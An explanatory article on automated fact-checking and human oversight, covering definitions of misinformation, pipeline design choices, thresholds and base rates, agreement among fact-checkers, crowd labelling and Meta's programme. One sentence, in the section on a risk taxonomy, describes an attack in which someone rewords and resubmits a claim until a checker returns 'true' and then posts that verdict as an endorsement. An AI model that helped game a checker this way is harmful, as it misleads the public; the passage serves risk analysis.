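# Human oversight of automated misinformation detection and fact-checking

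## What do automated checking systems do, and where do human choices enter?

Automated fact-checking uses software to select claims, gather evidence about them and propose or issue a verdict. Social media companies run such software on posts. Scientific publishers use related systems to look for mistaken papers, and welfare agencies use them to look for fraudulent benefit claims. A flag is a system's mark that an item is suspect. Someone has to decide what "false", "mistaken" or "fraudulent" means before the software can flag anything. Human oversight is people's power to set, inspect, correct or stop what the system then does.

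The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how much can depend on that definition. For most of 2020, Western media treated the idea that the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory as a conspiracy theory, but fact-checkers changed their position in early 2021. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, report that during the controversy Facebook automatically labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization (WHO) as misinformation, then corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship.

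### Falsity, intent, harm and law

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Many authors, however, use the word misinformation only when there is no intent to deceive. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of regulation, defines it as information that people share without malicious intent. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) adds that the best evidence publicly available at the time must show the information to be false or misleading, so an unchanged post can become misinformation, or stop being misinformation, as the evidence changes.

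The broad sense of misinformation, which includes disinformation, is the workable one for software. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) used almost 12,000 posts that professional fact-checkers had labelled in four EU countries. It merged misinformation and disinformation because content alone rarely reveals whether a poster meant to deceive. Its label still covers only verifiably false or misleading claims that "may cause public harm". The European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation has the same harm test and also requires a motive, either economic gain or an intention to deceive. *PCoT* (2025), a study of disinformation detection, takes "verifiable" in the EU's wording to exclude opinions and theories not yet proved, unless the author means to mislead. On that reading, a sincere post in 2020 about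 the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would not have counted as disinformation.

An honest error is a false statement that someone makes in good faith, as when a researcher copies a figure into the wrong column or a benefit claimant forgets a week's wages. Fraud is a false statement that someone makes knowingly to gain money or another advantage.

| | Falsity | Intent to deceive | Harm | Usual legal consequence |
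|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Required | Irrelevant | Required in some definitions | None for the poster |
| Disinformation | Required | Required | Required in the EU's definition | Varies by country |
| Honest error | Required | Absent | Possible | Correction or repayment |
| Fraud | Required | Required | Someone gains, or tries to gain, at another's expense | Penalties or prosecution |

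The boundaries are not sharp. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) describes a case in which someone posted, after an earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, that a lion had escaped from a zoo. Police arrested the poster for obstructing business by fraudulent means, an offence that requires a disrupted business as well as a false post. In welfare, wages that a claimant forgot to report leave the same gap in the records as wages that a claimant hid, so software that finds the gap has not established fraud.

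### One claim through the pipeline

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the work into detecting claims, retrieving evidence and verifying the claim, which includes writing a justification. A platform adds a fourth step, acting on the verdict. In an invented example, someone posts, "Tap water in Harlow Bay has twice the lead the law allows." The water company's annual report gives an average well below the legal limit, and a university laboratory measured double the limit in three of forty older houses.

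The system's scope determines whether it checks the post at all. Many systems rank claims by "check-worthiness", which commonly means that the general public would want to know the truth. The water post might rank low by this standard, because Harlow Bay has only 9,000 residents and the general public has never heard of it. Guo and colleagues call the concept subjective, and note that the public may think misinformation that harms marginalised communities less worth checking than misinformation that targets the majority. Alternatively, a system can select claims based only on whether readily available evidence could settle them. This test includes the water post but excludes claims such as "cubist art is beautiful".

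Small technical decisions also affect which posts get checked. *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which several language-model agents share the work. Its claim extractor looks for named places, organisations and quantities and for verbs such as "report", "show" and "estimate", and the language model is prompted to leave out opinions and speculation. The extractor would probably pick up the water post but not "Why is nobody talking about what's in our water?", though that question might frighten as many people. Researchers often use a cruder method, counting a post as misinformation if it links to a site on a list of unreliable ones. *False memories to fake news* (2026) criticises this method because it misses everything without such a link. It would miss the water post, which has no link.

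The next choice is which sources to accept, and it determines the verdict on the Harlow Bay post. Most systems assume a trusted body of information and, in the words of Guo and colleagues, define veracity as "coherence with the evidence" found there. The evidence refutes the post if the list of sources includes only the water company and the regulator, but is conflicting if the list also includes the university.

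Such lists can be long and carefully reasoned. For a Japanese test set, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, chose 1,397 web domains in advance. These included government bodies, universities, news organisations, companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and sites cited at least twice by Japanese Wikipedia pages on topics such as politics and disasters. They excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might give away the answer. They accepted listed companies as evidence because listing rules govern what those companies publish about their own products. That choice is defensible, but a resident of Harlow Bay might not make the same choice about the water company. Other lists are very short. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) covers five infectious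 diseases and takes its evidence from WHO fact sheets and the situation reports of Nigeria's disease control agency.

A checker that relies on a fixed list of sources also inherits any changes to those sources. On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism (The Transmitter, *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*, 2025). The old text reported no links between vaccine ingredients and autism. The new text describes the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not based on evidence. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). A checker that took the CDC as its authority would have stopped refuting the claim that vaccines cause autism, without any change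 to its code. This design is in use. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) describes a White House service, launched in September 2026, that promises answers "only from official government sources".

Finding the right passage within the accepted sources is a hard technical problem. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran nine models on four test sets. Verdicts were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence that human annotators had chosen than with evidence that the software had retrieved. On social media posts about climate, retrieved evidence made the language models less accurate than no evidence at all. Those language models were versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, so the size of the gap may be different for current ones. Current models still depend on the evidence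 they are given, because a verifier cannot take the university's measurements into account if it never receives them.

The system then chooses a verdict from its set of labels. If the only labels are "true" and "false", it has to give the post about Harlow Bay's water one or the other. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted", since most systems never assess the evidence itself, and many developers add a third label for insufficient information. Fact-checking organisations use finer scales, and one dataset that draws on them has up to 27 labels. On a scale that included "partly true", the water post would get that label.

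Verdicts also need a date. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. If the company replaces its old pipes in June, a verdict that was correct in May becomes wrong.

Developers train or score a system against ground truth, a set of labels made by people, who often disagree. Niwa and colleagues had three annotators judge each claim, then merged the answers under a rule that "refuted" takes precedence over "not enough information", because a judgement of "refuted" comes with evidence. One annotator who finds a contradicting page therefore outweighs two who find nothing decisive. The reason for the rule is sound enough, but a majority vote would have produced different ground truth from the same annotators.

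The last step is the action. This kind of software usually produces a score, and the system flags an item or acts on it when the score is above a set threshold. Suppose the water post scores 0.82, meaning an 82% probability that it is misleading. What happens next depends on the threshold and on the consequence that the company has attached to it. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) reports that Facebook at that time added a warning to posts that independent fact-checkers had rated false or misleading, reduced their distribution, and removed misinformation that might contribute to imminent harm. The same score of 0.82 could therefore lead to very different outcomes for the person who posted about the water.

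### What the performance figures measure

Developers report a system's performance using a few standard measures. Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them are misleading, meaning false, mistaken or fraudulent. That share is the base rate. Recall is the share of misleading posts that the system flags. With a recall of 90%, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 misleading posts and misses 1,000. The false positive rate is the share of sound posts that the system flags. If that rate is 5%, the system wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 sound posts.

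Precision is the share of flags that are right:

9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15%

More than five in six of the system's flags are wrong. It still classifies 949,500 of the million posts correctly, so its developers could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Precision is low in the example mainly because the base rate is low, and base rates vary a great deal between platforms. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that mis- and disinformation made up 20.1% of the relevant posts in their TikTok sample and 1.3% in their LinkedIn sample. With the example's recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 82% for the TikTok sample and 19% for the LinkedIn sample. These base rates depend on a choice of definition, because the denominator excludes posts that the fact-checkers called irrelevant, abusive or borderline, among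 others. If all labelled posts are included, the TikTok base rate falls to 11.2% and the imaginary detector's precision to 69%. The researchers also drew their TikTok posts from keyword searches on contested topics and favoured posts with many views, so a random sample of the whole platform could give quite different figures.

Test sets make detectors look more precise than they are in use. The project that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues studied built a dataset of roughly 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations. Of those claims, 95% were labelled misinformation, because fact-checkers mostly write about things they suspect. On a collection with that base rate, the detector above would have a precision of 99.7% instead of 15%, with no change to the detector itself.

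### Where a threshold comes from

Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong flags but more misses. A short derivation shows where to set it, given how serious each kind of error is.

Let *p* be the probability that a post is misleading, *W* the cost of a wrong flag and *M* the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it leaves the post alone, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Flagging is the cheaper course when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to:

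*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, it is 0.1. The water post scored 0.82, so the system flags it at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 but not at 0.9.

Across the whole batch of a million posts, the detector prevents 9,000 misses compared with doing nothing, but wrongly flags 49,500 posts. Running it at that setting is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a wrong flag. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should switch it off or raise its threshold.

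The rule assumes that the score is a real probability, so that about 82 of every 100 posts with a score of 0.82 are misleading. This assumption can fail when the base rate, the share of all posts that are misleading, changes. Suppose developers trained the model on a collection in which half the posts were misleading, then ran it on a platform where 1% are. If misleading posts and other posts each look the same in both places, the odds that a post with a score of 0.82 is misleading shrink by a factor of 99, and the true probability is about 4%. A team can correct for this if it knows the platform's base rate, but people have to label a sample of posts to estimate it.

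No such correction exists for the ratio of *W* to *M*. Accuracy, precision and recall count errors but don't measure how bad they are. Research can help inform the ratio. For example, a platform could measure how many readers a wrongly flagged author loses, or how many residents stopped drinking the water. Somebody still has to weigh these losses against each other, and they fall on different people. Neumann and colleagues distinguish the sources of a claim, the people it is about and the people who seek information from it. Wrongly flagging the water post silences its author and deprives residents of a warning. If the post is false and goes unflagged, it scares residents needlessly and damages the water company's reputation.

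The ratio also depends on the consequence. A wrong warning label harms an author less than a wrong removal, so a company might reasonably label posts at a threshold of 0.5 and remove them only above 0.9. *SIRF* (2026), which describes an industrial system for policing accounts and content, reports very conservative thresholds for automatic action. Its developers write that the balance between over-enforcement and under-blocking should be guided by business values and human oversight "rather than left entirely to the model". This assigns the judgement to people without specifying who they are.

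### The verdict, the performance and the definition

People can oversee three things in such a system. They can check a single verdict, as when a reviewer looks at the water post, reads the university's measurements and lifts the flag. An auditor can check the system's performance by having people label a sample of flagged and unflagged posts, then calculating precision and recall. People can also review the definition the system applies, meaning the rules on scope, sources, labels and the weight given to different errors, which determine whether the university's data counts.

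Controlling one of these does not give control over the others. A reviewer whose instructions allow only official sources will confirm the flag on the water post, and will be following the instructions correctly. This would happen even if reviewers did not tend to accept a machine's suggestions. An audit will also miss the problem if the labellers work from the same instructions. The system could then score 100% on precision and recall and still suppress every accurate post that relies on the university. In the Facebook case, the outlet's complaint got one label corrected, but the correction did not establish whether the rule behind the label was a good one.

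Work on the safety of these systems has focused on verdicts and performance. The taxonomy by Yajima and colleagues lists 32 risks specific to automated fact-checking, 17 in normal use and 15 under deliberate attack, and traces them from a risk factor through a hazardous situation to a harm. In normal use, for example, biased training data or fabricated language model output (the risk factor) leads to a misjudgement (the hazardous situation), and users who trust the result spread it (the harm). In an attack, someone keeps rewording and resubmitting the claim that an earthquake was artificial until the system returns "true", then posts that verdict as an endorsement.

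To test the list, they applied it to DEFAME, an open-source checker. DEFAME plans which tools to use, runs them, summarises the results and combines them with the claim. It then judges the claim and writes a justification, repeating the whole process up to three times if necessary. The test used a diagram of the system's data flows, so it shows where each risk could arise but not how often it does. It also revealed harms to third parties, such as defamation, that a standard method for assessing computer security had missed.

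Yajima and colleagues list 32 risks, but they don't include the risk that a system works exactly as its builders intended while applying a definition that the people it affects would reject. The nearest entry is unfair output that favours particular groups. The proposed remedies are better accuracy, protection against attacks, and warnings or contract terms for users, none of which gives anyone a say over the rules. Yajima and colleagues based their list on an earlier list of 20 risks of generative AI, and acknowledge that any gaps in that list will recur in theirs. The earlier list did include a relevant entry, "illegal surveillance and censorship", but they judged it unrelated to automated fact-checking.

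## Do people agree on what counts as misinformation?

### Where the labels come from

Much of the ground truth for checking software comes from professional fact-checkers. Organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States publish articles that each end in a verdict, and dataset builders collect thousands of these verdicts. The supply has begun to shrink: *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects, down from 464 in 2024. During 2025, more than 30 projects stopped posting and 10 started.

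Published verdicts also come too late for some purposes. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) needed labels for news articles within 48 hours of publication, before any fact-checking organisation was likely to have covered them. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine", and the most common answer became the label. If three of the six said false, two said true and one could not tell, the article counted as false.

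Researchers can get claims judged more cheaply by paying crowd workers small sums online. Other dataset builders hire annotators to compare each claim with a chosen body of evidence, as the Japanese team in the previous section did.

Most of these methods turn several opinions into one label, but a method can also preserve the disagreement. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) defines a post's credibility as the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would judge it not to be misinformation. The paper estimates this probability from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. It counts a Helpful rating as a vote for the note's judgement and a Not Helpful rating as a vote against it, though X itself scores notes differently. If a post's only note calls it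 misleading and has 30 Helpful and 10 Not Helpful ratings, the post's credibility is 10/40, or 0.25.

Because most posts attract few notes, Bayiz and colleagues add a verdict from a language model that reads related news articles, and give it the weight of ten Helpful ratings. The post's credibility rises to 20/50, or 0.40, if the model judges it sound, and falls to 10/50, or 0.20, if the model judges it misleading. The researchers stipulate their definition to have something workable to measure. One drawback is that a credibility of 0.5 could mean either that the raters were guessing or that half were sure of one answer and half of the other.

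### Converting one scale into another

Fact-checkers use different rating scales. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" down to "pants on fire". The Washington Post's Fact Checker gave false or misleading statements between one and four Pinocchios. Snopes has a scale from true to false, plus categories such as "scam", "satire" and "miscaptioned". Many research datasets use the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", and many detectors can only output "true" or "false".

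Anyone testing a binary detector on PolitiFact's verdicts therefore has to decide which ratings count as misinformation. Bayiz and colleagues coded the six ratings from 0 to 5, then counted every claim below a chosen cutoff as misinformation. The last column of the table gives the nearest label in an evidence-based dataset.

| PolitiFact rating | Code | With the cut at 3 | With the cut at 4 | Nearest evidence label |
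|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on fire | 0 | Misinformation | Misinformation | Refuted |
| False | 1 | Misinformation | Misinformation | Refuted |
| Mostly false | 2 | Misinformation | Misinformation | Refuted, for the most part |
| Half true | 3 | Not misinformation | Misinformation | None |
| Mostly true | 4 | Not misinformation | Not misinformation | Supported, for the most part |
| True | 5 | Not misinformation | Not misinformation | Supported |

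One dataset contains 1,165 claims from 2021 to 2024, with 200 for each of the six ratings except "true", which has 165. Researchers usually count the three lowest ratings as misinformation, which covers 600 of the claims, or 52%. Counting the 200 half-true claims as well raises the share to 69%, even though the fact-checkers' verdicts are the same.

The choice of cut also affects how well the software appears to perform. Bayiz and colleagues tested seven set-ups built on OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier. The scores depended heavily on the cut, and all seven set-ups matched the labels best with the cut at 4. A developer who picked the cut with the best score would in effect be defining misinformation as whatever the software detects most easily.

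Coding the ratings from 0 to 5 also implies that they are evenly spaced. PolitiFact defines "false" as not accurate and "pants on fire" as not accurate and ridiculous. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) points out that a ridiculous claim is no more false than any other false claim. An average therefore gives the step from 1 to 0, which measures absurdity, the same weight as the step from 3 to 2, which measures truth.

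"Half true" is the hardest rating to convert into a dataset label. A dataset builder who files half-true claims under "not enough evidence" records that the checker could not reach a verdict, when the checker had found the claims partly true and partly false.

Converting ratings to a common scale can create disagreement that the fact-checkers never had. In a 2017 draft, the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, checked the tables and found no such case. Lim had converted both organisations' ratings to five-point scales and then split each scale in two, which put neighbouring ratings in the middle on opposite sides. In four cases, for example, PolitiFact had said "mostly false" and the Post had given two Pinocchios. Glenn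 Kessler, who ran the Post's Fact Checker, told Poynter that the line between two and three Pinocchios was fuzzy.

### Does every claim have one true answer?

Some critics think there is a more basic problem than the scales. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They think both practices assume that facts are unambiguous and therefore not open to genuine political debate. They call this a naive political epistemology and conclude that fact-checking has no proper place in politics.

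Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied to critics of fact-checking that their sample was poor because it included outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also reported that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. This is meant as evidence of accuracy, since people who examine the same facts separately should reach the same verdict. Amazeen argued that fact-checking has a role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

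Uscinski (2015) rejected that inference in a rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, arguing that fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree with each other. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about the causes of social and economic events.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Uscinski accepts that fact-checking methods suit verifiable statements, and Amazeen says that fact-checkers deal only with statements they can verify. They still disagree about how many of the claims that fact-checkers rate are verifiable. For example, PolitiFact recently rated Donald Trump's statement "I've stopped six wars" mostly false. Whether Trump stopped a war depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a commentary from the US think tank AEI argues that without an objective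 way to know this, the rating is only an opinion about the evidence. The objection is fair for the causal part of the claim, but a checker could still establish whether six wars were under way and whether the fighting ended.

### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is a poor measure because two people answering at random would sometimes agree. Suppose two checkers rate the same 100 claims, agree on 80, and each call 70% of them false. If they assigned their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "false" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the claims and "true" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance.

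Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the checkers cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles three or more raters.

Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If each checker calls 95 of the 100 claims false and they agree on 90, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. Fact-checkers' verdicts lean heavily towards "false", so kappa can be low even when checkers usually agree. On a scale with several steps, basic kappa also counts a near miss as full disagreement. A high kappa wouldn't resolve Uscinski's objection either, because two checkers with the same bias would have one.

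### Which claims fact-checkers choose, and what they conclude

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared 1,178 PolitiFact articles with 325 from the Washington Post's Fact Checker, all on candidates in the 2016 US presidential race. Both organisations had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". According to the encyclopaedia article *Fact checking*, they gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements that both had checked, and close ratings to another 22.

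These figures can be reported as high or low agreement. The ratings were the same or close for 92% of the shared statements, but identical for only 64%. The draft's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52 and described it as well below what social scientists accept when they code data. The published kappa was 0.47, according to The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024). The Washington Stand is the news site of the Family Research Council, a conservative group that has contested fact-checks of its own posts.

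A much larger comparison found more agreement. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. They used software to find claims that both organisations had checked, whereas Lim's two raters had read article titles, according to the 2023 paper's appendix. The software matched 749 of the Snopes claims, about 6%, with PolitiFact claims. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 70%.

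Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The two rating systems have different categories | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes could not settle the claim and PolitiFact did | 13 |
| The verdicts truly conflicted | 1 |

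The conflicting pair of ratings concerned a 2014 column in which Ben Carson wrote that anyone caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it mostly false.

The figure of only one conflict in 749 depends on counting differences of focus as minor. One such pair concerned a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Both organisations knew that salaries had not changed since 2009, but Snopes rated the claim "false" while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the members' office budgets had gone up. A reader would learn much the same from either article, but a developer who trains software on the labels alone would miss the reasoning in the text that reconciles the two verdicts.

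Markowitz and colleagues separated three questions that earlier studies had tended to mix: whether fact-checkers choose the same statements, whether they consider them equally serious, and whether they agree on which are true or false. They took 513 statements that Trump had made as president and that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found 77% of them in the Washington Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims. PolitiFact's severity ratings and the Post's Pinocchios had a correlation of only 0.45. The two matched almost perfectly for "pants on fire" statements, but the Pinocchios for half-true statements looked close to random.

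PolitiFact and the Post almost always agreed on whether a statement was true or false. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, the Post had listed only one as false or misleading. But this test was one-sided, because the Post left statements it judged true out of its database. The researchers also compared PolitiFact's verdicts on 100 statements with those of Snopes and FactCheck.org. They found no conflicts, but Snopes had checked only eight of the statements and FactCheck.org only 21.

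Fact-checkers thus differ most in which claims they choose to check. The 77% overlap is exceptional, because the Post tried to record everything false that one president said. PolitiFact picks statements that seem misleading, significant and likely to spread. These are judgements about importance, and some writers want to make them more explicit. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) describes a proposal from the founder of Africa Check that fact-checkers should prioritise claims that could cause substantial harm.

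A gap in coverage can matter as much as a wrong verdict. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared how three organisations treated climate change, the national debt and the influence of racism. The organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism. Software trained only on the other two organisations' verdicts would have had no examples on that subject. Fact-checkers also differ in how often they find claims true. In the data of Lee and colleagues, Snopes found the claim true or mostly true in 29% of its articles, compared with 11% for PolitiFact.

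### Crowds against professionals

If professionals disagree, a crowd might do as well for less money. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, and 1,128 Americans each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

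The three professionals agreed only modestly with one another. Given four possible answers (true, misleading, false and can't tell), they all chose the same one for 49% of the articles, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. When they scored accuracy on a numerical scale instead, the average correlation between pairs of them was 0.62. It was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69). In the study by Aslett and colleagues, according to The Washington Stand, verdicts were unanimous on 45% of articles and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

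Small crowds came close to this standard. The average rating of eight people, split equally between left and right, correlated at 0.58 with the average rating of the three professionals. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66, above the 0.62 between individual professionals. That comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. If every pair of professionals correlated at 0.62, a fourth professional would be expected to correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. Even so, 0.66 is impressive for people who had read only a few lines. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) cites several other experiments in which fairly small groups were about as accurate as experts.

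Allen and colleagues also found that a politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers equally well on political and non-political articles. If fact-checkers agreed with each other mainly because of a shared political bias, the crowd should have disagreed with them most about politics. The result is therefore relevant to the argument between Uscinski and Amazeen. It counts against a purely partisan explanation, though it doesn't rule out a bias that the whole crowd shares.

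In the same experiment, people agreed more with the fact-checkers if they knew more about politics, did better on a test of reflective thinking, or preferred the Democratic Party, so an unbalanced crowd could give quite different labels. Seeing the publisher's name helped the crowd a little, but earlier research on ratings of whole publishers found that people distrust unfamiliar outlets, which would count against accurate reporting from a small newspaper.

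Crowd members can become worse at judging an article after researching it. In one of their experiments, Aslett and colleagues asked people to rate a false or misleading article, then to search online and rate it again. Of those who had rated it correctly at first, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it stopped believing it. This is probably because searching for a new false story often brings up other unreliable sites that repeat it. A company that asks its users to investigate before they vote therefore can't assume that their votes will be more accurate.

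Soprano's thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) found that crowd judgements often agree with those of experts, and that experience and timing affect the quality of the crowd's judgements. Soprano warns that the datasets used to train checking software may contain cognitive biases, which sometimes lead to serious errors.

### Accurate but misleading claims, and new evidence

Much of the disagreement concerns statements whose individual facts are correct. For example, Trump said, "I've won awards on environmental protection." He had received a personal award for donating land in New York State after a plan to build a golf course there failed. PolitiFact rated the statement half true, while The Washington Post gave it four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers". The two organisations differed over how much credit to give an exaggeration for being based on a fact.

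*And That's a Fact* (2024) describes a Danish case in which police reported progress with integration in Vollsmose, a residential area of Odense, and noted that eight of its nine parts had less crime than the city. The fact-checking programme Detektor criticised the report for distortion and cherry-picking, though the numbers themselves were not the issue. Two months later, Detektor criticised a broadcaster for claiming that integration was failing there on the basis of interviews with 11 Somali women. Both criticisms may well be right, but viewers of both still wouldn't know whether integration was working. To answer that, someone has to decide what successful integration means and which statistics represent it.

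Datasets differ in how they label claims that are accurate but misleading. Allen and colleagues gave their fact-checkers separate options for "false" and "misleading", while Aslett and colleagues combined them. Software trained on a combined label cannot learn to distinguish an invented crime figure from a real one quoted selectively. Soprano and colleagues had crowd workers rate seven dimensions of truthfulness separately, so their ratings can show that a statement is correct in one respect and poor in another.

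Other disagreements come from timing. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false and mentioned the Snopes verdict. Neither had made a mistake, but a dataset that included both articles without dates would contain conflicting labels for the same claim. Converting "unproven" to "false" would remove the conflict and label the DMX claim correctly, but the same conversion in 2020 would have labelled the laboratory theory of COVID-19's origin false when the evidence was inconclusive.

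### Where disagreement is noise and where it reflects values

Some disagreement is noise, meaning it would disappear if the checkers had the same evidence, the same scale and enough time. Most differences between Snopes and PolitiFact were of this kind. Different categories, mismatched claims and timing account for 168 of the 228 pairs. The other 60 differed in focus or interpretation. That is about 9% of the claims the two organisations really had in common, though the figure covers only claims that both had chosen to check. Clearer instructions and dated verdicts reduce noise, and so does having more raters per claim, because individual slips tend to cancel out.

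People who share all the evidence can still disagree because their values differ. They may disagree about which claims are worth checking, how misleading an omission is, or what a contested word means. They may also disagree about how sure to be before calling something false. In the Markowitz study, the four authors checked ten statements themselves and were unanimous on eight. They disagreed on the other two about how sure to be, with one author believing the statement was false but finding the evidence too ambiguous to say so.

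The Family Research Council's dispute with FactCheck.org shows why more raters cannot settle such cases. One of the group's journalists had said that a draft World Health Organization agreement on pandemics threatened national sovereignty, and FactCheck.org rated this partly false. The group pointed to clauses in the draft that would oblige countries to share medical products. FactCheck.org replied that such obligations leave a country free to set its own domestic policy. The two sides could agree on what the draft says and still disagree about whether a binding promise to other countries reduces sovereignty. A larger panel's result would reflect how many members held each view, so it would depend on who chose the panel.

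## Who decides when a company runs the checking?

On the largest platforms, the company chooses who does the checking. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, relies on professional fact-checkers in most of the world. In the United States, it replaced them in 2025 with users who write and rate notes on posts. On X, many people now ask a chatbot whether a post is true.

### Meta's fact-checking programme

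Facebook began working with independent fact-checkers in December 2016. By January 2025 the programme had ten partners in the United States and others in about 119 countries, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025), an article by one of those partners. Only certified organisations can take part. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) certifies fact-checkers around the world, and those in Europe can instead apply to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN). *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world’s fact-checkers* (IFCN, 2025) lists the IFCN's conditions, which include no party affiliation, no policy advocacy and a new assessment every year.

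Meta and the fact-checkers both help choose which posts get checked. Meta's *How fact-checking works* explains that the company's software looks for likely misinformation using signals such as user reports and comments that express disbelief. Meta may show a suspect post lower in people's feeds before anyone reviews it. The fact-checkers use their own editorial standards to pick from the posts Meta suggests, or find posts themselves. They then research the claim and rate the post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True.

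Meta's software applies each fact-checker's rating to copies of the same content. Suppose a fact-checker rates a screenshot of the Harlow Bay water post False, and 400 other people have shared the same screenshot. The software finds those copies and labels them too, even if the rating is mistaken. It generally doesn't label a resident's post that makes the same claim in different words, because a small change in wording can change whether a claim is true. Labelling copies is how a few dozen organisations can have such a large effect. Mündges (2026), citing Meta's own reports, writes in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that 49.3 million pieces of content in the EU received a fact-checking label in 2025.

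Meta decides how a rating affects a post. It sharply reduces the distribution of posts rated False or Altered, and reduces it less for those rated Partly False. It labels posts rated Missing Context and stops recommending them, but doesn't otherwise reduce their distribution. Accounts that repeatedly share content rated False or Altered can temporarily lose advertising income.

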